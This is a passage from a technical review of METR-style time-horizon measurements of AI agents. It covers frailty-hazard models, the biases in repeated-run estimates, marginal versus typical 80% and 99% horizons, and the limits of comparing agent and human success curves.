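In the older suite, repeated runs add little information for o3 and GPT-5, whose pooled slopes already implied a rising hazard. They add more for the other three AIs, whose slopes alone are consistent with a constant hazard. However, Zhao did not split the older suite's comparison between batches by the source of the human times, and that split removed the result in the newer suite. None of the intervals are adjusted for the number of AIs and analyses tested.

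The data allow two checks on the frailty model. First, the model requires k to be at least β, so the estimated 1/k should never exceed 1/β. Only one of 52 estimates does, the one for davinci-002, an old OpenAI model. Second, the model predicts that the pass^3 curve lies 1.58 times as far from the single-run curve as the pass^2 curve does. The shifts estimated from pairs and from triples disagree significantly for 5 of 20 AIs in the newer suite and 3 of 31 in the older one. Only one of those eight is among the strongest AIs.

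*The reliability gap*, an October 2026 preprint on Research Square by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría, fits curves to pass^4 using the same runs, and its results support the same conclusion. Zhao reports that the length at which four runs all succeed half the time was, on average, 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in the older suite and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. Under the frailty model, this ratio is 4^(1/k), so a constant hazard would make it 4. The observed averages correspond to 1/k of about 0.61 and 0.63. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, a slope of 0.8 would make the ratio 8. Merlet Echavarría interprets the ratio as a gap between capability and reliability and does not model hazards. Since the data are the same, his figures support Zhao's calculations but would share any bias from how METR collected the runs.

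### What can bias the estimate

**Correlated runs** are the most serious threat to the finding of rising hazards, because they can produce it by themselves. If two runs agree for reasons other than the task's difficulty, pass^2 moves closer to the single-run curve and 1/k comes out too small. In Zhao's worked example, a leftover correlation of 0.1 turns a true 1/k of 0.5 into 0.37. (A negative correlation of the same size turns it into 0.63.)

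Zhao compared runs from the same batch with runs from different batches to see whether launching runs together makes them agree more. For the strongest AIs in the newer suite, the extra correlation was −0.11, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.07, and it would have to be at least 0.26 to raise any of their estimates to 1. In the older suite, the interval was −0.43 to 0.82, which includes the 0.57 or more needed there, so the results for that suite rest on pairs from different batches. The test is also weak, detecting a simulated extra correlation of 0.1 only 5 to 13% of the time. Using pairs from different batches also doesn't protect against a correlation that persists from batch to batch.

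A task needs at least two runs to enter the analysis, and at least two batches to enter the safer one. This selection doesn't bias the estimate if length and difficulty separately affect a task's chance of having enough runs, but it can if, for example, METR reran hard tasks more often when they were long. Zhao gives two examples with a true 1/k of 1. The estimate is 1.14 if a task's chance of entering equals the agent's chance of failing it, and 1.73 if it equals the chance of passing. Both errors make the hazard appear to fall. Other kinds of selection could make it appear to rise, and the data can't show which kind is present.

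A changing mix of tasks can push the estimate either way. The procedure compares pass^2 at one length with single-run success at a greater length. If the longer tasks are of a harder kind, single-run success falls sooner, the distance between the curves shrinks, and the hazard appears to rise. If they are of an easier kind, the distance grows and the hazard appears to fall. In Zhao's examples, a true value of 0.5 is estimated as 0.32 or 0.70. METR's suite probably contains both effects, since capture-the-flag contests are concentrated in the two-to-four-hour range and difficulty for AI barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes.

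If the errors in human times are classical, they bias the estimate against rising hazards, because recorded lengths then vary more than true ones, which stretches the distance between the curves. Berkson errors leave the distance unchanged. In Zhao's example, classical errors as large as those in a single timing raise 1/k by 5.8%, and errors as large as those in a guess raise it by 10.9%. The increase depends on how widely the true lengths vary, and the formula gives about 15% and 27% if their standard deviation is a factor of 7.4. Zhao also tried the SIMEX correction, which lowered the median 1/k of the strongest AIs from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer suite and from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older one. These corrections go too far if the errors are Berkson.

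Filtering on outcomes means dropping tasks because of how agents did on them. Tasks that every AI passes or every AI fails show how much difficulty varies, so an analyst who discards them because they seem uninformative makes the remaining tasks look more alike than they are. In Zhao's simulations, this filter raised 1/k by 0.15 to 0.32, which makes hazards look as if they fall, while the unfiltered estimates were off by at most 0.02.

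### Two readings of a shape above 1

If k really is about 2 for the strongest agents, and the prefix assumption holds (a long task begins like a shorter one of the same kind), then the hazard rises as the agent works. Compounding errors would have this effect. For example, an agent that misunderstands a file format early on may write several programs that depend on the mistake, each of which makes failure more likely.

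Without the prefix assumption, k describes only how quickly failure becomes more likely from shorter tasks to longer ones of the same frailty. A value of 2 would then mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time, but the risk could still be constant throughout each task. Suppose a person needs twice as long to debug a system with ten parts as one with five, because an experienced programmer ignores most of the possible interactions between parts. Five parts have 10 possible pairwise interactions and ten parts have 45. An agent that examines them all, with the same small chance of a fatal mistake each time, has 4.5 times as many chances to fail on a task that takes a person twice as long. This gives k = 2.2, even though the agent is no more error-prone at the end of the task than at the start.

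The two explanations call for different remedies. If errors compound, checking the work halfway and handing it to a fresh agent would remove the accumulated mistakes and lower the risk for the second half. If the longer job only contains more chances to fail, the fresh agent would face the same risk per interaction as the one it replaced. METR's runs fit both explanations because each task has only one length, so distinguishing them requires running the same task repeatedly at several lengths.

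## Reporting 50%, 80% and 99% horizons when tasks differ

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an 80% horizon of 15 minutes can mean two things. It can refer to marginal success, meaning that the agent's mean success rate over all 15-minute tasks is 80%. It can also refer to typical success, meaning that the agent has an 80% chance of passing a 15-minute task of average difficulty for that length. If all 15-minute tasks were equally hard, the two would be the same.

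A team that gives an agent whatever 15-minute jobs come in needs the marginal figure, because some of those jobs will be unusually hard. The typical figure suits a researcher who wants to track an agent's ability separately from the spread of difficulty in a particular suite. Someone with one recurring job needs only the agent's pass rate on that job, because an average may reveal little about a single task. For example, GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

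### Why the two agree at 50% and part at 80%

Moss's item-response model assumes that difficulty is spread symmetrically around the average for each length, with one standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 4.7 in length. Suppose an agent's success on tasks of the same relative difficulty falls with length at a log-logistic slope of 1.5. At the length where it has a 50% chance on an average task, it has a 9% chance on a task one standard deviation harder and a 91% chance on one a standard deviation easier. These differences cancel across the whole spread of difficulty, so marginal success, which averages over all tasks of that length, is 50%, the same as typical success.

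At the length where the agent has an 80% chance on an average task, the effects of harder and easier tasks no longer cancel. A task one standard deviation harder lowers its chance to 28%, while a task one standard deviation easier raises it only to 98%. The mean over all tasks of that length is about 70%, so the marginal 80% horizon must be shorter than the typical one.

The statisticians Scott Zeger, Kung-Yee Liang and Paul Albert published an approximation in 1988 that gives the size of the difference. A logistic curve closely resembles the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, and adding normally distributed variation to a normal distribution only makes it wider. The pooled curve is therefore still nearly logistic, with a gentler slope:

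pooled slope ≈ per-task slope / √(1 + 0.346 × v)

Here v is the variance in the agent's log-odds of success across tasks of the same length. In the example, one standard deviation is 1.5 × ln 4.7 = 2.32 units of log-odds, so v is about 5.4. The square root in the formula is then 1.69, and the pooled slope is 1.5/1.69, or about 0.89. The 80% horizon would be 0.40 of the 50% horizon with a slope of 1.5, but it is 0.21 with a slope of 0.89. An agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would have a typical 80% horizon of 24 minutes and a marginal one of 12 or 13 minutes.

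Steeper curves for single tasks would make little difference. Even if the agent passed every task below some difficulty threshold and failed every task above it, a 4.7-fold spread would keep the pooled slope at or below about 1.1. Such a spread would produce slopes like those fitted to METR's data, which are mostly between 0.6 and 1.1. We can therefore infer little from those fitted slopes about how abruptly an agent's success falls on tasks of one kind.

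### The exchange between Moss, Kwa and Barry

Moss's model gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a typical 80% horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons apply to tasks of typical difficulty and overstate capability by roughly an order of magnitude.

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original paper, disagreed in the discussion under the post, arguing that METR's fit is already closer to the marginal horizon. Its data points near one hour include every run on every task of that length, and METR never calculates an average difficulty. Barry agreed with Kwa and added that a model has to average over the spread in difficulty explicitly only if it separates a task's difficulty from its length. METR's model doesn't separate them, so the spread ends up in the fitted slope, as in the calculation above. Moss accepted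 that calling METR's method typical had been wrong, but doubted that a fit which never averages over the spread could be exactly marginal.

In his Bayesian model, Barry defined the 80% horizon as the length at which the expected success rate on a single attempt is 80%, which is the marginal definition. His 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. He thought part of the difference came from his choice of data, since his 50% horizons were often higher too. Most of his results were within the error bars. This is modest evidence that METR's 80% horizons are too low, contrary to Moss's claim.

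The size of Moss's gap is also hard to explain. The two 80% horizons differ 26-fold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 22-fold for Claude Opus 4.5 (110 minutes and 5 minutes). Moss attributes the gap entirely to the variance in difficulty, but a 4.7-fold spread in difficulty could by itself separate the two horizons by a factor of 3.7 at most. The discrimination parameter, which Moss's model allows to differ from task to task, may also contribute. Barry pointed out that a horizon calculation has to average over this variation too. On a task with very low discrimination, even a strong agent's chance of success stays well below 100%, however short the task is.

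Moss's marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes would mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed one in five runs on tasks that take a person less than a minute. METR's fitted curve predicts about one in 75. Failures on easy tasks strongly affect that fit, so failures that frequent would have made the curve far flatter. Moss's corresponding figure for frontier models is about six minutes. He thought this sounded short but was willing to believe it because agents seldom grasp exactly what a user wants at the first attempt. That may be true of everyday work, but METR's tasks are well specified. For METR's suite, 15 minutes or somewhat more is the better estimate.

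### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

METR notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures have serious consequences or the results are hard to check. The 50% horizon is of little use for such work. The 99% horizon would be more useful, but it depends almost entirely on which formula the analyst fits.

Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic curve's. The January 2026 analysis he was discussing gives a tenfold gap and, at a 99.9% success rate, a hundredfold gap. (It labels both figures 99.9%, but the tenfold gap is presumably for 99%.) A small difference in the fitted slope is enough to explain the difference between the tenfold and twentyfold gaps. The table shows the horizons of an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

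| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, β = 1.13 | 18 minutes | 62 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.97 | 14 minutes | 32 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

The Weibull 99% horizon is one twentieth of the first log-logistic horizon and one tenth of the second. At 99.9%, the gaps are about 120-fold and 44-fold, one above and one below the published 100-fold gap. Both values of β are ordinary for METR's agents. No person completes a task in 0.07 seconds, so at that length the formula no longer describes anything measurable.

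Part of the disagreement already appears at 80%, where the Weibull horizon is about half the first log-logistic one. Curves that agreed at both 50% and 80% would differ less in the tail. With β = 1 and κ = 0.82, for example, the gap at 99% is 1.8-fold.

Only short tasks, where failures are rare, can show which curve is right, because both formulas can fit any plausible results near the 50% horizon. With β = 1 and κ = 0.82, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon fails 1.6% of one-minute tasks under one curve and 2.4% under the other. Telling these rates apart reliably would take about 2,500 different one-minute tasks. Running a hundred tasks 25 times each would not be enough, because runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome.

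METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. That is roughly the fewest tasks on which a perfect record would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Scoring errors would also have to be far rarer than 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could succeed on more than 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. By contrast, an agent that misreads the instructions in 2% of runs, whatever the task length, really would have no 99% horizon.

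METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, but it expects their trend to resemble the 50% and 80% trends, which have been very similar to each other. Even if that is right, the trend doesn't determine the 99% horizon itself, which could be 3 seconds or a minute for the same agent.

### How much the 50% and 80% horizons depend on the method

The uncertainty at 50% and 80% is smaller but still considerable. METR's bootstrap intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions, and Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis. Across the alternative curves he tried in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80%. Other models' horizons varied less because they are further from the length of the suite's longest tasks.

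Changing the set of tasks and correcting for errors in human times moves the results further. The ranges below cover the methods that Barry combined with his noise correction: three logistic variants, the Weibull and, for the 80% horizon only, local smoothing.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit, all tasks | 12 hours | about 1 h 10 min |
| Noise-corrected, all tasks | 6 h 49 min to 7 h 51 min | 1 h 14 min to 1 h 30 min |
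| Noise-corrected, private tasks only | 5 h 9 min to 5 h 36 min | 1 h 1 min to 1 h 11 min |

The 50% horizon falls by more than half from the top row to the bottom row, while the 80% horizon stays between an hour and an hour and a half. This is probably because the suite has many tasks of about an hour and few of more than eight. For the strongest agents, the 80% horizon may therefore be more reliable, which is surprising because METR describes it as something of an afterthought. However, Barry's noise correction is very uncertain. He suggests raising 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, but finds it hard to rule out anything between 0 and 50%.

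On 8 May 2026, when METR published a figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it added a notice to its results page warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing suite. The longest tasks take about 30 hours, but very few take more than 16. A horizon of more than 16 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 is therefore best treated as a lower bound. The limit does not necessarily apply to horizons measured with the longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update, although Kinniment and colleagues say in the update's title that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

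### Comparing agents and following them over time

Comparisons between agents measured on different task suites can be badly off, and by different amounts at 50% and 80%. In Zhao's fits, GPT-5's 50% horizon doubled when METR changed its suite, but the slope also fell, so the 80% horizon rose by only a fifth, from 35 to 42 minutes. METR attributes such revisions mainly to the change of tasks and to random noise in the runs.

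The ranking of two agents on the same suite can also depend on the success rate. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's figures for the leading models before GPT-5. Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. But o3 and Claude 4 Opus shared the longest 80% horizon, 20 minutes, so Grok 4's must have been shorter. The fitted curves for Grok 4 and o3 therefore cross somewhere between 20 and 92 minutes. If these figures are taken at face value, o3 was more likely to succeed on short tasks and Grok 4 on long ones.

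A crossing between two agents' curves may not reflect a real difference between the agents. Barry's tests on held-out tasks favoured a single slope for all agents, and curves with the same slope cannot cross. The two horizons also depend on each other, because METR fits only two parameters. If an agent improves only on tasks near its 20% horizon, its fitted curve flattens and its 80% horizon can fall, even though it does no worse on any task. A crossing should count as a real difference if it reappears on other tasks, or if the raw pass rates on short and long tasks show the same pattern without a fitted curve.

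Trends over time are more robust than single horizons. If the spread between tasks stays the same, reporting the marginal horizon instead of the typical one lowers every agent's figure by the same factor. This delays the date at which agents reach a given horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged. Moss's 22-fold gap for Claude Opus 4.5 amounts to about four and a half doublings, or 18 months if horizons double every four months. In Moss's exponential model the delay is about 1.7 years.

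Doubling times were similarly stable when ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times, changing by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the difference between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. He could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

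A bigger problem for the trend is that the kind of task changes with length. Tasks hardly get harder for AIs between 2 and 30 minutes, so Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth while agents were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range may be due to which tasks METR happened to have.

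A different mix of tasks can also produce a different trend. The November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is a good reason not to treat an 80% horizon from METR's suite as the 80% horizon for a company's work. Newsroom America's account of METR's November update supports the same caution. It reports that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding, and that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The slower growth at OpenAI does not prove the essay's claim that the charts are misleading, because METR's own results would lead one to expect lower horizons on messier work, and the tasks that staff give to agents probably change as the agents improve, which would affect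 the measured growth.

### When success rates can be multiplied

People often estimate success on a long job by multiplying the success rates for its parts. If an agent passes half of all two-hour tasks, this method gives 0.5⁴, or about 6%, for an eight-hour task. GPT-5's record shows how this estimate can be wrong. In a simplified version of that record, the agent always passes a third of two-hour tasks, always fails a third, and has an even chance on the rest, so its average success rate is 50%.

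Suppose an eight-hour task consists of four two-hour stages of the same kind, and that one stage doesn't make the next any harder. The agent completes all four stages on every task of the first kind, none of the second and 6% of the third, or 35% of tasks overall. The shortcut's estimate is nearly six times too low because it treats each stage as a fresh draw from the whole mix of tasks. If errors compound, so that the risk rises from stage to stage, the true figure falls below 35% and the shortcut underestimates it by less.

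Multiplying success rates is correct in two situations. The first is when tasks are drawn independently from the mix, so the agent's chance of passing four random two-hour tasks is 6%. The second is when the agent repeats one known task in independent runs, provided the analyst uses the success rate for that task and not the average for its length. If an agent has a 90% chance of producing a weekly report correctly, its chance of getting four in a row right is 0.9⁴, or 66%.

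However, the known task's success rate needs careful measurement, because multiplication also magnifies errors. Eight passes in eight runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 69% (at 95% confidence), which would give only a 23% chance of four correct reports in a row. The rule also covers only repetitions of the task. The success rate on a longer version depends on how the hazard changes within the task.

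### What to report next to a horizon

Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, such as one of the relation between human time and difficulty for AIs. A reader can judge a published horizon much better if the following come with it:

- **The definition.** State the success rate and whether it applies to a random task of that length or to one of average difficulty. For most practical uses the random task is the right choice.
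- **The slope and its interval,** or at least the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fit, with the name of the curve.
- **The result from a second method,** such as a Weibull curve or a logistic with one slope for all agents. If the two differ by more than the error bars, the horizon depends mainly on the formula.
- **The tasks near the horizon.** Give the number of task families within a factor of two of it, how many of them have measured human times, and what kinds of work they cover. Mark any horizon beyond the reliable range of the suite as a lower bound.
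- **The version of the suite,** with any earlier agents in the comparison rerun on the same version.
- **Passes and attempts for each task,** which let others estimate the spread between tasks and the chance that repeated runs all succeed.

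## Comparing agents with humans

People's success rates fall off much more slowly on long tasks than agents' do. The professionals who timed METR's tasks succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At 12 hours, eight times as long, their success rate was still above 20%, as Ord noticed when he proposed his half-life model. A constant hazard would predict 0.4%. (His paper says 6.25%, because it halves the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it. The gap is therefore wider than he thought.)

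Hamilton (2026), whose Weibull fits convinced Ord that agents' hazards decline, estimated κ at about 0.37 for humans and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading agents. If a group of people with κ = 0.37 and an agent with κ = 0.6 both had a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, the people would pass 22% of 12-hour tasks and the agent 9%. On 11-minute tasks, the agent would pass 82% and the people 73%.

Hamilton's explanation is that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while agents make random errors at a steadier rate. When he added GPT-5 and Claude Opus in February 2026, their overall hazard was about the same as humans', but κ was still lower for people. He took this as a sign that people are better at correcting their errors, provided the Weibull model is the right one. Ord had suggested the same in 2025. If they are right, developers should train agents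 to become less likely to fail as a task goes on, instead of relying on scale.

Some evidence counts against reading κ as a measure of error correction. Kwa and colleagues sorted samples of failed runs by cause. GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of its 31 failed runs, while the later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Agents had apparently become much better at adapting to mistakes, yet Hamilton found no tendency for κ to fall in stronger models. However, the samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks.

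### Pooling people as well as tasks

In 2025 Ord also offered an explanation that doesn't rely on error correction. METR fits a separate curve to each agent, so an agent's curve combines results from different tasks only. The human curve combines results from different tasks and different people, so differences in ability between people can make its hazard fall, just as differences between tasks do.

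Suppose that all hazards are constant, that the agent and the human pool have the same 50% horizon, and that tasks vary equally for both, with a gamma frailty of variance 0.5. People also differ from each other, which raises the variance for the human pool to 1.5. This implies a variance between people of about 0.67, because independent frailties with mean 1 multiply and (1 + 0.5)(1 + 0.67) ≈ 1 + 1.5. If the frailty between people follows a suitable rescaled beta distribution, the product is exactly gamma.

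| Human time, relative to the 50% horizon | Agent | Pool of people | One person with the average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| 4 | 14% | 24% | 8% |
| 16 | 1.7% | 10% | 0.9% |

The pool does better than the agent on long tasks and worse on short ones, although no one's failure rate in the example falls as a task goes on. The pool's successes on long tasks come mostly from its most reliable members. A person at the 10th percentile of failure rates would pass 73% of tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon. The person in the last column does worse than the agent at every length.

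In the example, the 90th percentile of people's failure rates is about 33 times the 10th, and reproducing the measured gap would take much larger differences between people. A Weibull curve with shape κ implies a variance of 1.64/κ² in the logarithm of the time to failure, which is 4.6 for agents (κ = 0.6) and 12.0 for people (κ = 0.37). If hazards are constant and tasks vary as much for people as for agents, the remaining 7.4 has to come from differences between people, which means one standard deviation in their failure rates is a factor of 15.

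METR's timings show a much smaller spread. Barry's analysis for METR (2026) implies a standard deviation of a factor of 2.2 between successful attempts at the same task. The true spread must be larger, because that figure leaves out everyone who failed. People's fields also differ, so a machine-learning engineer may fail a cybersecurity task that a specialist finds easy. Still, a factor of 15 would be surprising among professionals with similar backgrounds. Tasks that take people the same time should also vary less in difficulty for people than for agents, so the differences between people would have to be even larger to explain the gap. Pooling people probably accounts for part of the gap but not all of it.

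### How METR collected the human attempts

METR wanted to know how long tasks take, and its conditions were poorly suited to measuring how often people succeed. It paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged people to guess quickly, or to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Others failed because they lacked the expertise, or gave up for unclear reasons, possibly boredom or an interruption.

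Applying the method used for agents to these human attempts gives a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues would have expected about eight hours, since people were paid to work for that long. They consider 1.5 hours artificially low and warn against comparing it directly with the horizons of AI models.

Giving up could also explain why the human curve is so flat. METR's fitted human curve has a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of 0.55 (0.38 in base 2), according to the post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* This curve predicts 25% success at 12 hours. If people really had an eight-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, which is typical of agents, but abandoned 37% of attempts at tasks of an hour or more for reasons unrelated to their ability, they would pass 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and 26% of 12-hour tasks, almost exactly as the fitted curve predicts. To match the curve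 on shorter tasks, they would have to abandon about 22% of 15-minute tasks and 7% of one-minute tasks, which seems plausible.

The 37% is chosen to match the result at 1.5 hours, so only the agreement at 12 hours is informative. It shows that an agent-like curve combined with quitting can look like a human curve with κ near 0.4. METR recorded the contractors' screens and audio, so it could check how often they quit and why.

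Agents also give up on tasks: premature abandonment was the most common cause of failure among the 32 o1 runs that Kwa and colleagues examined, accounting for 16 of them. But an agent's quitting is evidence about its ability, whereas a contractor who leaves for a better-paid task may have been able to finish the original one.

Because METR averages only the successful times, its task lengths also depend on who succeeds. Suppose four people attempt a task. An expert finishes in 30 minutes, and the other three give up after two hours. METR records a 30-minute task with a 25% success rate. If four people all finish another task in three hours, METR records a three-hour task with a 100% success rate. This flattens the human curve, because hard tasks that only experts finish end up at short lengths.

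The human success rate also has something like a floor at long lengths. A task has a measured length only if at least one person finished it. Nguyen and Fithian count roughly four attempts per task, so the human success rate on such a task can't be much below a quarter, however long it is. Tasks that nobody finished have estimated lengths, and would pull the curve down if METR included them. In any case, the curve at 12 hours can be based on only a few successes, because people were paid for at most eight hours.

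The human data for the single-step tasks, which are the shortest, come from METR's own employees rather than its contractors. METR dropped five of the original 71 single-step tasks because more than one person had failed them. Dropping them raises human success on the shortest tasks and so steepens the human curve. The biases in the human data don't all run in the same direction, and nobody has estimated their combined effect on κ.

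### Measuring agents against the human curve

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the human curve despite these problems. It argues that METR's horizons, which are set at a fixed success rate, are a poor measure of human-level ability. People's success rates vary with task length, so there is no reason to require an AI to succeed half the time at every length. The post instead defines an agent's horizon as the length at which its fitted curve crosses the human one. The agent is more reliable than METR's contractors on tasks shorter than this and less reliable on longer ones.

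With h and β for the agent and h_H and β_H for people, the crossing t* is given by

ln t* = (β ln h − β_H ln h_H) / (β − β_H)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of about 0.82 on METR's original suite. Its curve crosses the human curve at about 4.5 hours, where the predicted success rate is 36% for both.

Measured this way, agents' horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The post also argues that the growth is faster than exponential. If agents' slopes keep getting shallower until they equal the human slope, the denominator reaches zero and the crossing moves to infinity, so agents are ahead at every length. A fixed-percentage horizon could become infinite only if success stopped declining with length. In a statistical comparison that penalises extra parameters, a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at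 a finite date) received 99% of the weight for the human-relative horizon and an exponential received 1%. For the 50% horizon, the exponential was slightly ahead. The comparison leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the post warns that the result is quite sensitive to which models are included.

Claude Opus 4.5's slope on the original suite was almost the same as the human one, which seemed to confirm the prediction. The post also included a hypothetical group of people who would pass 50% of 16-hour tasks, whereas METR's curve predicts 22%.

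| Human curve | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's (22% at 16 hours) | 440 minutes | 444 billion minutes |
| Hypothetical stronger group (50% at 16 hours) | 39 minutes | 36 minutes |

The 444 billion minutes is about 840,000 years, and the post advises against taking the number literally. But using the stronger group changes the ranking of the two agents as well as the size of the horizons. It has a much smaller effect on the projected date when agents overtake people at every length, which moves from September to December 2026, or to April 2027 for a group that would pass 80%.

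METR's later changes to its tasks and fitting method also affect the result. Opus 4.5's slope on the newer suite is 0.80, and with a 50% horizon of five hours, its curve would cross the same human curve at about 57 hours. A proper comparison would refit the human curve on the newer suite too. The horizon where the curves cross is too sensitive to small differences in slope to show a trend, since it can fall from 840,000 years to a few days when METR revises its suite.

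Much of the rapid growth in t* also follows from the formula. If the slopes stay fixed, t* is proportional to h raised to the power β/(β − β_H), where h is the 50% horizon. With slopes of 0.82 and 0.55, the power is about 3, so t* doubles three times each time h doubles. If h doubles every 6.8 months, t* doubles about every 2.3 months, close to the published 1.9, even if agents aren't catching up with people in any new way.

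The claim of faster-than-exponential growth therefore depends on whether agents' slopes are converging on the human one. A commenter under the post listed the ratios of 50% to 80% horizons, which depend only on the slope, and saw no consistent trend before Opus 4.5. The author replied that the slopes of OpenAI's models show a statistically significant but noisy trend. Extending that trend would delay the crossover until about 2029. In Barry's held-out tests for METR, a single slope for all agents predicted the results best, which is a further reason to doubt convergence. If agents share one slope, there is no convergence, and t* grows exponentially.

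Differences between tasks and people make even an accurately measured crossing between the agent and human curves hard to interpret. An agent's slope can become shallower because its results have become more uneven between tasks of the same length. If GPT-5's slope were 0.65 instead of 0.82, with the same 50% horizon of 137 minutes, its crossing would move from 4.5 to almost 14 hours, even though it would succeed less often on every task shorter than its 50% horizon. In METR's fits, a few extra failures on trivial tasks can make the slope shallower, so an agent's crossing can move to longer tasks because it got worse at easy ones.

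The human slope has the same problem. If differences between people and a tendency to quit have flattened the human curve, a typical person who kept working would have a steeper one. With a human slope of 0.82 and the same 98-minute horizon, GPT-5 would be ahead at every length. But without the quitting, the human horizon would probably also be much longer than 98 minutes, which would favour people. The length at which the curves cross could therefore move in either direction, and METR's current human data aren't enough to determine when agents overtake people.

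### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would require people and agents to attempt the same tasks with the same tools and stopping rules. METR's contractors, for example, could use AI tools on the RE-Bench tasks, which may have raised their scores. An experimenter should assign tasks at random, pay people by the hour or in some other way that doesn't reward quitting, and record when and why anyone stops. If someone leaves because of an interruption, the analysis should treat the outcome as unknown after that point, not as a failure.

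Task lengths should come from timing one group of people, and the human success rates on the curve should come from another. Which people are timed matters too. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* cautions that fitted horizons depend on the human baseline as well as on the kind of task.

The analysis then needs separate terms for people and tasks, as in

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ability of the person − difficulty of the task + fit between person and task

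The last term accounts for specialists who do unusually well on tasks in one field. Estimating the first two requires several people per task and several tasks per person. The agents' results can go into the same model, with each agent treated as a person. The analyst can then compare an agent with a person of average ability, or one in the top tenth, instead of with the whole pool.

The fit between a person and a task is much harder to estimate than the fit between an agent and a task. We can run an agent on the same task many times to separate fit from luck, but a person who repeats a task remembers the first attempt. With only one attempt per person, we cannot tell whether someone failed because the task didn't suit them or because they were unlucky.

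Using two different people in place of two runs doesn't solve this. In the worked example, at the 50% horizon, a person who could attempt a task twice afresh would pass both attempts 36% of the time. Two different people would both pass 28% of the time, because they share the task's frailty but each has their own frailty too. Entering the 28% into Zhao's procedure for repeated runs would give an estimated within-task shape of 0.6, so the hazard would appear to fall even though it is constant for everyone in the example.

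A better substitute would be two versions of the same task that differ in their details, such as two bugs of the same type in different programs. Each person would attempt both in random order, so that the experimenter could estimate how much practice on the first helps with the second. Experimenters can test this substitute on agents, which can also attempt the same version twice. If an agent's results agree as often across two versions as across two runs of one version, the versions are probably similar enough to use with people.

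An easier check is to pool several agents, so that their curve is built more like the human one. The analyst would pick one agent at random for each attempt, just as different people attempted different tasks in METR's data, and fit one curve to all the results. If the pooled curve were as flat as the human curve, the human curve's flatness would not be evidence of a specifically human skill.

The result depends on which agents are in the pool. Three agents with slopes of 0.82 and 50% horizons of 10 minutes, 1.5 hours and 13.5 hours would pass an average of 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and 24% of 12-hour tasks, close to the human figures of 50% and 25%. The middle agent alone would pass 15% of the 12-hour tasks. But the shortest and longest horizons are roughly as far apart as those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, a much wider range than one would expect among METR's contractors. A useful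 pool would contain agents that differ about as much as the people do, and measuring how much people differ requires the same design with several people per task and several tasks per person.

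## Experiments that observe one task at several lengths

Repeated runs suggest a within-task shape k of about 2 for some of the strongest agents. Either their failure rate rises as they work through a task, or it is constant within each task but higher in longer tasks. More data of the kind METR collects can't distinguish these explanations. If an agent passes a two-hour task half the time, more runs would estimate that 50% more precisely, and more two-hour tasks would show how much pass rates vary, but both explanations predict the same results for all these runs. Their predictions differ only for how many runs have already failed partway through the task. With k = 2, 84% of runs get through the first hour without failing if the failure rate rises, compared with 71% if it is constant.

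Zhao therefore calls for experiments that run an agent on nested versions of the same task and plant errors in its work. Researchers can also observe what happens within a task by scoring every step of a long run.

### Nested versions of one task

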